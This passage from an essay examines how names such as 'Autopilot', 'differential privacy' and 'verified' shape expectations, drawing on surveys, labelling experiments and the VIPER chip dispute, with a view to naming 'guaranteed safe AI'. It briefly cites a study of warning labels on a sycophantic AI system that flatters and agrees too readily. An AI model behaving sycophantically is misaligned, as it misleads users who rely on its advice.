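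The 48% reflects what people infer from the name alone. Owners can also read Tesla's manual, which called the steering function a "hands-on feature", and someone who had read it might have answered the survey differently.

A smaller experiment by the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety research organisation, shows that an early impression of a product can survive use of it. Ninety drivers who had never used a Level 2 system received brief training on a real one and then drove it. As *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (2024) explains, some learned to call it "AutonoDrive" and had training that emphasised its capabilities, while others got a different name and a different emphasis. Many of the differences in understanding and confidence between the groups remained after the drive, and some had grown. The name and the training changed together, so the experiment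 can't show how much of this was due to the name.

### What regulators decided about Tesla's names

Tesla has defended its names before regulators mainly by arguing that it had explained them. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) reported that a lawyer for Tesla told a 2025 hearing in California that the company had "clearly and consistently" said that the cars need supervision. The judge rejected this defence. According to Electrek (2026), the judge described Tesla's naming as part of a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

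California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the judge's findings in December 2025. Its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), covers both "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and cites a sentence in Tesla's marketing about trips that need no action from the person in the driver's seat. The department gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot". Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by no longer using the word in its Californian marketing, the department confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. It argues that the department never proved that consumers were misled, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

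Tesla's argument concerns evidence that the IIHS survey lacks. The survey shows that people draw unsafe conclusions from the word "Autopilot" alone, but it doesn't show how many buyers still held those conclusions after seeing Tesla's explanations. An experiment that gave people the complete sales page under two different names would come much closer to a full test.

Tesla changed the other name, "Full Self-Driving", to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the Californian department accepted that this clarified the need for a driver. Dutch regulators approved the system in April 2026 but stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported that German officials still called the name misleading. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026)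 reported that by October 2026 Tesla's European websites were using "Tesla Assisted Driving", while the American site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

AI researchers could add a qualifier like the bracketed "supervised" to their own agenda's name, calling it "conditionally guaranteed safe AI". The regulators' decisions don't show whether this would work, because they reflect legal standards and bargaining as well as drivers' beliefs, and the 2018 survey did not include a name with a qualifier. But the European objection is easy to understand, since "full" and "supervised" conflict and a reader has to decide which to believe.

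### A mathematical guarantee of privacy

Differential privacy is the closest of these cases to a provable guarantee of AI safety, because it rests on a theorem. Suppose a group publishes statistics about its members' salaries. The group's method is differentially private if the published results would be almost equally likely whether or not any one member's data were included. Formally, if D and D′ are databases that differ in one entry, then for every set S of possible outputs of the method A:

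Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The numbers ε and δ set the strength of the guarantee. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely. If δ is zero and ε is 5, it can make a result up to about 148 times as likely. Both settings count as "differentially private", just as a tight and a loose bound on the risk of harm could both count as a quantitative safety guarantee.

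The guarantee also depends on where the protection starts. In the central model, the organisation collects everyone's real salary and adds random noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks into the organisation finds the real salaries. In the local model, each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, so the hacker finds only noisy salaries.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, studied what people expect from this guarantee. They collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic work, and found that most did not distinguish between the two models. They used these to write six short descriptions. They asked 1,208 Americans to imagine sharing either their salary with a pay-transparency project or their medical records with a research charity. A randomly chosen group was told nothing about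 privacy protection, and everyone else read one of the six descriptions.

Some results in the table are odds ratios, relative to the group that heard nothing. A ratio of 2 means the odds doubled, which would raise a share of 50% to about 67%. A dagger marks statistically significant results.

| Content of the description | Believed hackers could not learn their data | Believed sharing with other organisations would not reveal it | Willing to share their data |
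|---|---|---|---|
| It is the "gold standard" and the strongest guarantee available | 1.94† | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| It adds statistical noise to the data | 1.96† | 2.22† | 0.96 |
| It lets analysts learn from data without compromising privacy | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.48 |
| Companies like Apple and Uber use it | 1.86† | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| People who join run almost no risk | 2.58† | 2.27† | 1.37 |
| A technical definition | 1.56 | 1.90† | 0.94 |

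The team tested how six descriptions affected expectations about six possible kinds of disclosure, and 18 of the 36 effects were significant. They did not correct for the number of tests, but chance alone would probably produce only about two significant effects.

The "gold standard" description contains only praise and nothing about how the method works, yet it nearly doubled the odds that people thought hackers could not get their data. They would be right about a local system but wrong about a typical central one, where hackers, police with a court order and the organisation's own analysts could all reach the real data. The same description can therefore be accurate for one product and misleading for another, although both satisfy the theorem. Similarly, an official who reads that an AI system has "the strongest guarantee of safety available" could not tell whether the guarantee covers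 deliberate attacks or only ordinary use.

This experiment does not strictly measure the effect of a label, because all six descriptions used the name "differential privacy" and the comparison group had no reason to think there was any protection at all. It was sensible for people to become somewhat more confident when they learned that some protection existed. The evidence of a problem is that their confidence rose unevenly. People who read that Apple and Uber use the method became more confident about protection against hackers but not against sharing with other organisations, though nothing in the sentence they read supports that distinction. They seem to have filled the gaps with their own ideas about what large technology companies are good at.

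As the last column shows, no description made people significantly more willing to share their data. This is the best evidence in these studies that raised expectations need not change decisions. Cummings and colleagues had found in a separate survey that assurances can matter. Among people who worried about hacking, those who learned that there was no such risk had about three times the odds of sharing as those who learned that the risk was high. They suggest that the descriptions often made people more confident about one danger when they were worried about another. However, the results don't rule out a modest effect, since the odds ratio for the description about learning from data could plausibly be anywhere from 0.96 to 2.29.

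An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues did find that people shared more sensitive information under differential privacy. The researchers used longer descriptions of differential privacy and excluded anyone who twice failed a question about what the description meant. People may need to understand a guarantee before it affects what they do. If so, a name alone would influence decisions less than it influences first impressions.

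### Applying the results to funders and policymakers

Of the people in these studies, doctors and pharmacists most resemble grant reviewers, who also have relevant training and make choices that affect others. But the doctors in the survey spent only a few minutes on an imaginary drug. Otis Brawley of the American Cancer Society told Thompson that doctors often learn a great deal about new drugs from colleagues and medical societies before approval. Grant reviewers who study a full proposal are similarly well informed, which would probably reduce the effect of a name. A legislator who sees only a briefing note is more like the drivers who heard only the name "Autopilot".

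Who chose the word probably matters too. Robert Wergin, who chaired the American Academy of Family Physicians, told Thompson that "breakthrough" looks like marketing in a drug company's advertisement but not when it comes from the FDA. An experienced funder may similarly discount a name that researchers give their own agenda. If a government agency then adopts "guaranteed safe AI" as a programme title, the phrase gains official authority even though the mathematics hasn't changed. The drug experiments are closer to this second case, so they may overstate the effect of a name that appears only in a research paper.

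These experiments all measured what people expected or chose at the start, and none followed participants until a drug failed, a car crashed or an organisation lost its data. The results support the first half of the prediction drawn from van Lente's theory, that a stronger name raises expectations, but they do not show whether people who saw that name would judge the same failure more harshly.

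## Experiments and polls on words for AI

Most words for AI don't imply a promise about the system, but they can still affect what people think of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, noticed that researchers had asked the public about decisions by an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", often telling people little else about the system. They tested in two experiments whether the choice of term changed the answers.

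### Ten terms without a description

In the first experiment, 397 people, most of them British, each answered questions about one of ten terms by rating their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about six properties. They read no description of a system, so only the term varied. The table shows the average ratings for six of the terms on four of the properties.

| Term | Familiar | Controllable by humans | Human-like | Competent |
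|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.34 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |
| Computer program | 3.80 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.98 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Robot | 2.54 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Automated system | 3.46 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 2.29 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |

The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in familiarity, 36% in tangibility (whether the word brought a shape or a clear picture to mind), 18% in competence, 14% each in controllability and human-like qualities, and 11% in complexity.

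The largest effects are the least surprising, since most people use computers and few have knowingly used a statistical model. The result for competence matters more here. "Artificial intelligence" scored more than half a point higher than "sophisticated statistical model", though either term could describe the same program for screening job applicants.

This advantage disappeared when the questions became concrete. The same participants compared their system with a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and no term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence". Ratings varied much more by task. On a five-point scale, they were 1.7 points lower for diagnosing mental illness than for identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led people to treat every term as "not a human". Another possible explanation is that people judging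 a specific ability rely on what they know about the task. If so, a safety agenda's name should have less influence on a funder who asks what the agenda would do about a particular hazard than on one who forms a general impression.

### The same decision under different terms

The second experiment kept the description the same while varying the term, so it measured a label effect in the strict sense. Each of its 622 participants read one of two versions of a short story about a worker called Chris, taken from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one version, a manager or a system assigns Chris to check part of a factory machine. In the other, the manager or system evaluates Chris's performance from recordings of customer calls. When the decision came from a system, the story used one of six terms for it. Participants rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7.

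| Who or what decided | Fairness of evaluation | Trust in evaluation | Fairness of assignment | Trust in assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
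| A manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

For the evaluation, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence". That is nearly one standard deviation, which is a lot for a change of phrase. But each of these groups had only about 40 people, and this is the largest of many differences, so the true difference is probably smaller. "Sophisticated" is also praise, which the other terms lack, yet for the assignment the same phrase received the lowest trust of all.

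The terms made no significant difference to a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which covers topics such as bias and the chance to appeal. Langer and colleagues think effects on the separate questions may have cancelled each other out.

"Artificial intelligence" had scored well on competence in the first experiment, but it ranked last on trust when the task was evaluating staff. People can evidently think a system is capable and still not want it to judge them. An impressive name for a research agenda might similarly raise expectations of what the work can do without increasing support for it.

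The choice of term could have changed the conclusion of Lee's study, which had found little difference between trust in an algorithm and trust in a manager when the job was assigning work. The new experiment also found little difference when the algorithm was called a "computer program" or "robot", but the other four terms led to significantly less trust than in a manager. This contrast is smaller than it sounds, because "robot" and "artificial intelligence" were only 0.2 points apart, on opposite sides of the threshold for significance.

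Again the task mattered more than the term. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was about 2.5 points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it, roughly twice the largest effect of any term. The researchers tentatively suggest that people look harder for clues, including the name, when they doubt that a machine should do the job at all. They also expect specific information, such as a 95% accuracy rate, to weaken the effect of a term.

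### "Trustworthy", "certified" and "verified"

Words of assurance are closer to the names of safety agendas, but experiments with them have given weaker and less consistent results. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, followed by three stories about AI that helps drivers plan, park or steer. The two groups' stories differed only in that word. The groups' average ratings on four questions about blame, accountability and confidence differed by at most 0.08 on a five-point scale.

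The groups differed significantly on two of eight further questions. The "trustworthy" group agreed more that the technology would be easy to learn and that it "cares" about people's well-being. Only the well-being result remains significant after correcting for eight tests. Even that difference may not be due to the word, because this group had read a definition in which trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. Both words are also compliments, so the experiment can't show how using either one compares with using no label.

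A certification label raised trust in AI in a Swiss survey. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people to rate AI in one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. The researchers then introduced the "Digital Trust Label", which an organisation can earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria, and asked for the same ratings again. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 points for high-stakes uses and 4.6 points for low-stakes ones.

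No group gave both ratings without seeing the label, and participants could easily have guessed which way their answers were supposed to move. Some of the increase may also be reasonable, since passing an audit is real evidence about a product. In interviews with 12 other people, eleven found that the label's definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two found this for "fair user interaction". So even when a label reports an audit's result accurately, most people can misunderstand what the auditors checked.

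People seem to want AI to be "verified" without knowing what the word means. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that, of the AI seals in the study, participants understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most. The seals generally did not affect trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how people respond to the language of proof. Its 520 participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest. One group had an AI adviser called FinBot with no quality label. A second read that FinBot had been certified by TÜV, a German inspection body best known for checking cars. A third read that FinBot had passed mathematical verification and came with "formal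 guarantees for its correct functioning". A fourth had a human adviser.

| FinBot's description | Trust (1–5) | Feeling of understanding it (1–5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality label | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 |
| Verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 |

Describing the adviser as verified did not clearly increase trust. The median investment was €65,000 with the verified version and €50,000 with the other two, which Tausch and colleagues take as a hint that verification influences behaviour. But two statistical tests found no significant difference between the investments (p = 0.54 and p = 0.42), so chance could easily explain the gap. The only clear effect of the description was that people felt they understood the verified adviser better than the unlabelled one. They had read only a few sentences about verification, and the experiment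 did not test whether they actually understood more.

Unlike the drug and driver-assistance studies, this experiment included a product failure. Half the participants learned that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. The researchers expected the loss to damage trust in a verified adviser most, much as van Lente's theory suggests. Trust fell after the loss, but with no clear difference between the advisers. This is a weak test of the theory, because the guarantee hadn't raised trust to begin with, so it had created no inflated expectations. Participants also read that the market was partly to blame, and a guarantee that the adviser works correctly doesn't cover the market.

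Another experiment did find such a backlash, though the evidence is thin because it comes from a summary by OwnYourAI, a software vendor. Poor performance violated people's expectations more when the system had a certificate, and their trust fell as a result. The two results are compatible if a label has to raise expectations before it can make a failure more damaging to trust.

Warnings have also had modest effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on a sycophantic AI system, one too ready to flatter and agree. A label disclosing the sycophancy lowered moral trust in the system by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had little effect on people's susceptibility to its advice. A notice disclosing only that the system was AI made no detectable difference. As with the descriptions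 of differential privacy, the wording affected people's opinions more than what they were prepared to do.

### Names for the field and its causes

Advocates have also tested which messages about AI and related causes appeal to the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public. Messages about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, did worst in every demographic group. These messages describe different harms, so a campaign that switched from one to another would change its subject as well as its wording.

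Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran several studies comparing terms connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. "Longtermism", the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, was consistently less popular than other terms. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did relatively well whether people saw the term, a description or both. Participants also generally preferred specific causes, including AI safety, to broad ideas such as longtermism.

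"Effective giving" was popular as a term but less so when a description came with it. The name may suggest something more attractive than the content, or the description may simply have been dull. The studies measured how much people liked the terms, and someone can like the sound of "AI safety" without expecting anything in particular from it. Because "AI safety" and "longtermism" refer to different things, the preference for one over the other doesn't show how people would respond to AI safety under another name.

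The evidence on how people understand "alignment" is much more casual. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong ran some Twitter polls on whether the term means making AI do what its developer or owner intends, or making AI that is good. The answers split fairly evenly. The voters were whoever saw the polls and chose to answer, so the split doesn't show what AI researchers think, let alone officials. It could also be the result of guessing, if many voters had no settled view.

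The polls still suggest that people use both meanings. A modest number of sincere votes for each meaning is enough to show this, and a fairly even result makes it likely that both received some. But the polls can't show that the ambiguity changed what anybody expected of alignment research.

### Experts and people with firm opinions

None of these experiments varied the name of an AI safety agenda or tested how funders or policymakers respond to a name. The participants were mostly members of the public, so it is an open question whether experts would react the same way. Langer and colleagues suggest that computer scientists might react less to a change of term because they know that several of the terms are interchangeable, or more because they notice technical differences that others miss. Expertise could also weaken or strengthen reactions to "guaranteed". A formal methods researcher would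 know to ask about the assumptions, but might also be quicker than others to object when the word is applied to an estimate.

Tausch and colleagues would like to see tests on professionals, such as people who buy robo-advisers for banks. These buyers would be a reasonable stand-in for funders, because both spend an institution's money.

People's trust in AI may depend more on what they can check for themselves than on their expertise. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, one interviewee had no difficulty trusting AI when they chose the model themselves, but said they would trust it least as a user. This is the reverse of MacKenzie's certainty trough. One interview can't overturn that theory, which concerns users already committed to a technology, but it is a reason not to assume that funders will be more easily impressed than researchers.

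A label could also have little effect on people who already hold firm opinions of AI. Dorsch and Deroy suggest this as one reason why people's intention to use the technology was the same under both labels. In the Swiss survey, trust rose less for the low-stakes uses, where it was already higher.

The experiment about Chris complicates this, because the terms mattered most for the evaluation of staff, which people already disliked on average. But the low average doesn't show that people held firm opinions, and ratings for that task also varied more from person to person. A word may have the most influence on people who are uneasy but undecided. If so, the name "guaranteed safe AI" would most influence officials who are new to the subject, and probably not the commenter who dismissed the agenda as "vaporware".

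## The dispute over "verified" programs and chips

Computer scientists argued over the word "verified" for more than a decade, first about programs and then about a chip from a British defence laboratory. The dispute began among researchers, later involved customers, and very nearly went to court.

Proving programs correct is almost as old as the modern computer. McCarthy (1989) mentions in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. The word "verified" was ambiguous early on. A report co-written by Luckham called a program "verified" once someone had proved it consistent with its documentation, but presented this as a step towards programs that "can be guaranteed to do what their authors intended". Documentation can fail to capture that intention, so a program can meet the report's definition and still not do what its authors intended.

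### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they explain the proof to colleagues, referees read it, and others use the result and would notice if it led to contradictions. The process is slow and sometimes fails. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In a later case, American and Japanese topologists proved contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and could not find a mistake in either. The Japanese group began to doubt its result only when a third group's proof supported the Americans.

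They argued that program proofs can't go through this process because nobody wants to read them. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer knows that the program is formally correct, but not how safe it is or what happens when it exceeds its limits. They suggested that people who verify programs stop calling their results "proofs".

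They also worried that designers who believe a system cannot fail will remove its safeguards, which makes any failure much worse. They called this the "Titanic effect" and gave the example of Euclid, a programming language built for verification. Its designers made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected people to verify every Euclid program. This is good evidence that an expectation influenced a design, but the expectation came from the designers' confidence in their method, and they might have made the same choice if the method had a plainer name.

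Working programmers liked the article. In the letters published as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), a business computing manager was grateful for its explanation of why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, wrote that the expensive errors were in specifications, and that a proof cannot reveal them because the program meets its specification.

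Leslie Lamport defended proof, comparing a program that nobody has shown to be correct to a conjecture. He wanted the magazine to require an ordinary, human-readable argument for the correctness of every program it published. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that De Millo and colleagues had attacked a view that only the most naive advocates of verification held, although he admitted there were "quite a few" of them.

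Another verification researcher conceded more in a reply in the same set of letters, writing that most people in the field, the researcher included, had long held the criticised view, but that it had been obsolete for at least two years. According to the researcher, specialists now distinguished program correctness (the program meets its specification) from specification correctness (the specification is what users want), and only the first could be proved. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification didn't forbid it.

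The researchers had therefore narrowed the meaning of "correct" but kept the word. Someone who knew the older meaning could not tell from the name that the claim was now weaker.

### Algorithms and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer restarted the argument nine years later with *Program Verification* (Fetzer, 1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause things to happen in a machine. He argued that deduction can establish facts about an algorithm, but what a machine will do depends on its physical condition, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance" was impossible even in theory. His argument concerns the gap between the real machine and the model S in the procedure that Seshia and colleagues describe.

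In *Editorial Process Verification* (Communications of the ACM, 1989), ten researchers, including Nancy Leveson and Donald Good, wrote that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee and that Fetzer had attacked "a parody" of their work. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and criticised the editors for publishing it. Fetzer answered that even if the exact phrase was missing from the literature, the idea was there, and pointed to the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra.

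Fetzer had some reason for this. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), quotes Hoare's claim that people can, in principle, work out from a program's text, "by means of purely deductive reasoning", all the consequences of executing it. Taken literally, that includes what happens when the machine overheats. Hoare may well have been thinking of an ideal machine, but he doesn't say so there.

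The two sides disagreed much less about what a proof can do than about the word "verification". Three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, described verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions about running programs. Fetzer wrote in an online reply that he had always accepted it as a branch of applied mathematics. Both positions are compatible with a conditional guarantee. The dispute was mostly about whether the word implied more than that, and whether respected people had used it that way.

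Barwise, a logician, thought the specialists had confused themselves as well as their readers by often failing to distinguish a computer from their mathematical model of it. When Fetzer forced them to choose, they wanted their theorems to be about the real computer. John Dobson and Brian Randell, whom the magazine had invited to put the dispute into perspective, blamed advocates for overselling verification. They also blamed Fetzer for treating a proof as the reason a program is correct, when it is only evidence that certain kinds of error are absent.

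### What had been proved about VIPER

By then, people were also having the same disagreement about a commercial product. In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor for equipment that could kill people if it failed, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. The chip was deliberately simple. It had no interrupts, and it stopped if an arithmetic result was too large to store.

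The laboratory named the chip VIPER, for "Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability", and "verifiable" means only that someone could verify it. Kershaw, the project leader, warned in *The VIPER Microprocessor* (1987) that a proof about a program shows only that the program meets its specification when it runs on hardware that meets the hardware specification, and that "either or both specifications may still be wrong".

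That was in November 1987. In December, Charter Technologies said in promotional material that VIPER was the first microprocessor on sale with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". Charter became the ministry's commercial licensee a month later.

RSRE had hired Avra Cohn and her colleagues at the University of Cambridge to do part of the proof. The plan was to describe the chip at four levels of detail and prove that each level matched the one above it. The top level specifies how each instruction changes the memory and registers. The "major state" level divides an instruction into phases such as fetching and reading memory. The block model describes components such as the arithmetic unit, and the gate level describes the circuit. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) and *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of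 the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991) explain how far the work got.

| Connection | What people had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | Cohn completed a machine-checked proof of more than a million steps | Both levels use the same unexamined symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof does not cover arithmetic |
| Top level to block model | Cohn worked out what the block model does for every type of instruction | Nobody finished proving that this matches the top level |
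| Block model to gates | RSRE ran simulations with more than 6,000 input patterns | Nobody proved that the patterns cover every case, or that the complete arithmetic unit is correct |
| Gates to the physical chip | Engineers tested chips | No proof can cover a physical object |

Even a complete proof would not have covered some of the chip's safety features. VIPER stops if its memory doesn't respond in time, and an operator can reset it from outside. The top-level specification describes neither behaviour, so proving that the chip meets the specification could not show that they work.

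The chips were already in production when Cohn began. She found minor errors in the top two descriptions, but none of them appeared in the chips, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. The proof was therefore about descriptions that had only an informal link to the product.

Cohn argued that nobody should call a system "verified" without naming the levels involved, the behaviours left out and the assumptions made. She noted that engineers state such assumptions in the formal theorem but that advertisers can easily overlook them. She wrote that another promotional claim, that designers had proved the gate-level logic correct, "could be called a false claim".

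Two years later, Brock and Hunt, who reviewed the work for NASA, concluded that VIPER "has not been formally verified". They accepted that its designers had verified it "in the traditional hardware engineering sense", by simulation and informal checks. An engineer and a logician could therefore disagree about whether VIPER was verified and both be right.

This doesn't excuse the claim of a proof, because according to Cohn, VIPER's designers themselves understood "verification" to mean a complete formal proof in an explicit logic, and by that standard the work was unfinished. Salespeople were not the only ones who overstated it. Brock and Hunt quote a 1987 journal article in which two of the designers wrote that formal methods had been used to prove that the gate-level designs conform to the top-level specification. That claim fits poorly with MacKenzie's certainty trough, which predicts that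 makers are less confident than their backers, although Kershaw's caution fits it well.

In his foreword to the NASA report, Kershaw conceded that the proof was incomplete. He added that, "as Fetzer and others have pointed out", it is not strictly justified to claim a proof of any physical device. Fetzer's objection applies to every chip, while the missing steps were a fault in this project that more work could have repaired.

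### Customers, lawyers and a defence standard

The word had practical consequences when customers relied on it. Teknis, an Australian company, threatened to sue the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation, according to a July 1990 *Computer Weekly* article reproduced in Windley (1990), *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. Teknis was using VIPER to control railway signals and crossings in a project worth 12 million Australian dollars, and had been working with the chip for 18 months before the critical reports alarmed it. Charter said it had not seen Cohn's 1988 report until mid-1989. Marconi, which made the circuits, wanted to discuss "what could be guaranteed for Viper", but said the ministry had cancelled the meeting.

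The ministry told the newspaper that this was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that nothing is absolutely fail-safe. The second point is true, but Teknis wanted to know whether the chip met its sellers' claims. A proof can be complete even though the chip it describes may still break.

Expectations inside government fell too. In April 1988, a minister told Parliament that he expected VIPER to be in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988). In May 1991, another minister said that the ministry was not using the chip in any safety-critical system (Hansard, 1991). He still defended it as the best design available, said that nobody had found an error in it, and described the disagreement over "proved" as a debate among theoreticians. He declined to say more because of "current legal proceedings".

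Charter had brought those proceedings against the ministry for misrepresentation. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* explains that Charter went bankrupt before a court could hear the case, so no judge ever ruled on what "proof" means for a microprocessor. Hansard's *Charter Technologies liquidation* shows that the company had liquidators by 24 June 1991.

The ministry had meanwhile defined "formal proof" in its Interim Defence Standard 00-55 of April 1991, which called for formal methods in safety-critical software. In a formal proof, every step follows by the rules of a logic, whereas a "rigorous argument" only outlines how such a proof could go. A supplier working to the standard could therefore no longer present an outline as a proof. The standard covered software, not chips, and VIPER was not its cause, since the ministry had begun drafting it well before the lawsuit.

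In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) saw the case as reflecting a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". The case also shows one way a word can lead to a dispute. Researchers used "proof" with conditions, brochures left the conditions out, and a customer who had planned a railway system around the result felt misled on learning of them. Van Lente's theory of promises that turn into requirements describes much the same sequence.

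The case doesn't show how often this happens, because products that end in lawsuits are more likely to be written about than those whose buyers never questioned the word "verified". It is also unclear how much the word contributed to VIPER's commercial failure. Marconi had no commercial orders for the chip in 1990, but VIPER couldn't multiply or divide without extra software or hardware, and customers might have avoided it however it was described.

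### The record of verified software

De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real system. They were wrong. Researchers have since verified real systems, and these can be used to judge how much assurance the word gives.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into machine instructions. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers on millions of randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler sometimes produced wrong code. CompCert's errors were in parts that the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed them, testing that used about six years of processor time found no more wrong code.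 This is impressive evidence for verification, because the proved parts lacked a kind of bug that the tests had found in every other compiler.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to users, and others invalidated the verification guarantee. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The study found none in the protocols that had been proved correct.

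A proof seems to work very well for whatever it covers, and the remaining bugs tend to occur just outside that. "Verified" is therefore accurate for the core of these systems but misleading for the whole product a customer installs. Neither study shows how many bugs a typical verified system has, because the researchers chose a few well-known examples, and the CompCert test looked only for errors that random programs can reveal.

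AI is now changing which part of the work is hardest. *VERINA* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write code, a specification and a proof in the language Lean. The best model wrote a sound and complete specification about half the time, but fewer than one in twenty of its proofs succeeded on the first attempt. Other models did far better in Dafny that year, according to the results Tegmark reported. AI has since produced machine-checked proofs of famous open problems, so the low proof figure is surely out of date.

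If proofs become easy to produce, many more programs will be labeled "verified", and more of the remaining risk will be in specifications. A model that writes both the program and its specification can make the same mistake in both and then prove that they agree. De Millo and colleagues made this point about human programmers in 1979, arguing that such a proof has value only if the program and the specification have independent origins.

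### Proved theorems and verified systems

In pure mathematics, a machine-checked proof comes much closer to settling the matter. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kempe thought he had proved it in 1879, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did so in 1976, using a computer to work through more than a thousand cases. Some mathematicians distrusted the result because nobody could check all of the computer's work by hand. *Formal Proof* (Gonthier, 2008) describes a later version that the proof checker Coq verified in full, including the computer's part.

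One can still doubt whether Coq is sound and whether the formal statement matches the theorem. But the statement is short, and thousands of specialists know what it should contain. A map in this sense is a mathematical object, so the proof does not have to model an environment in which hardware can overheat or lose its network connection.

Fetzer's distinction still applies when someone uses the result. Suppose engineers wrote a program, based on the proof, that gives each region of a mobile phone network one of four frequencies so that neighbouring regions never interfere. They would be unwise to call the network "proved" because the theorem is, since they would still need to know whether the code matched the proof, whether the compiler and the chip worked, and whether signals reached no further than the neighbouring regions.

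## The dispute over "provable security" in cryptography

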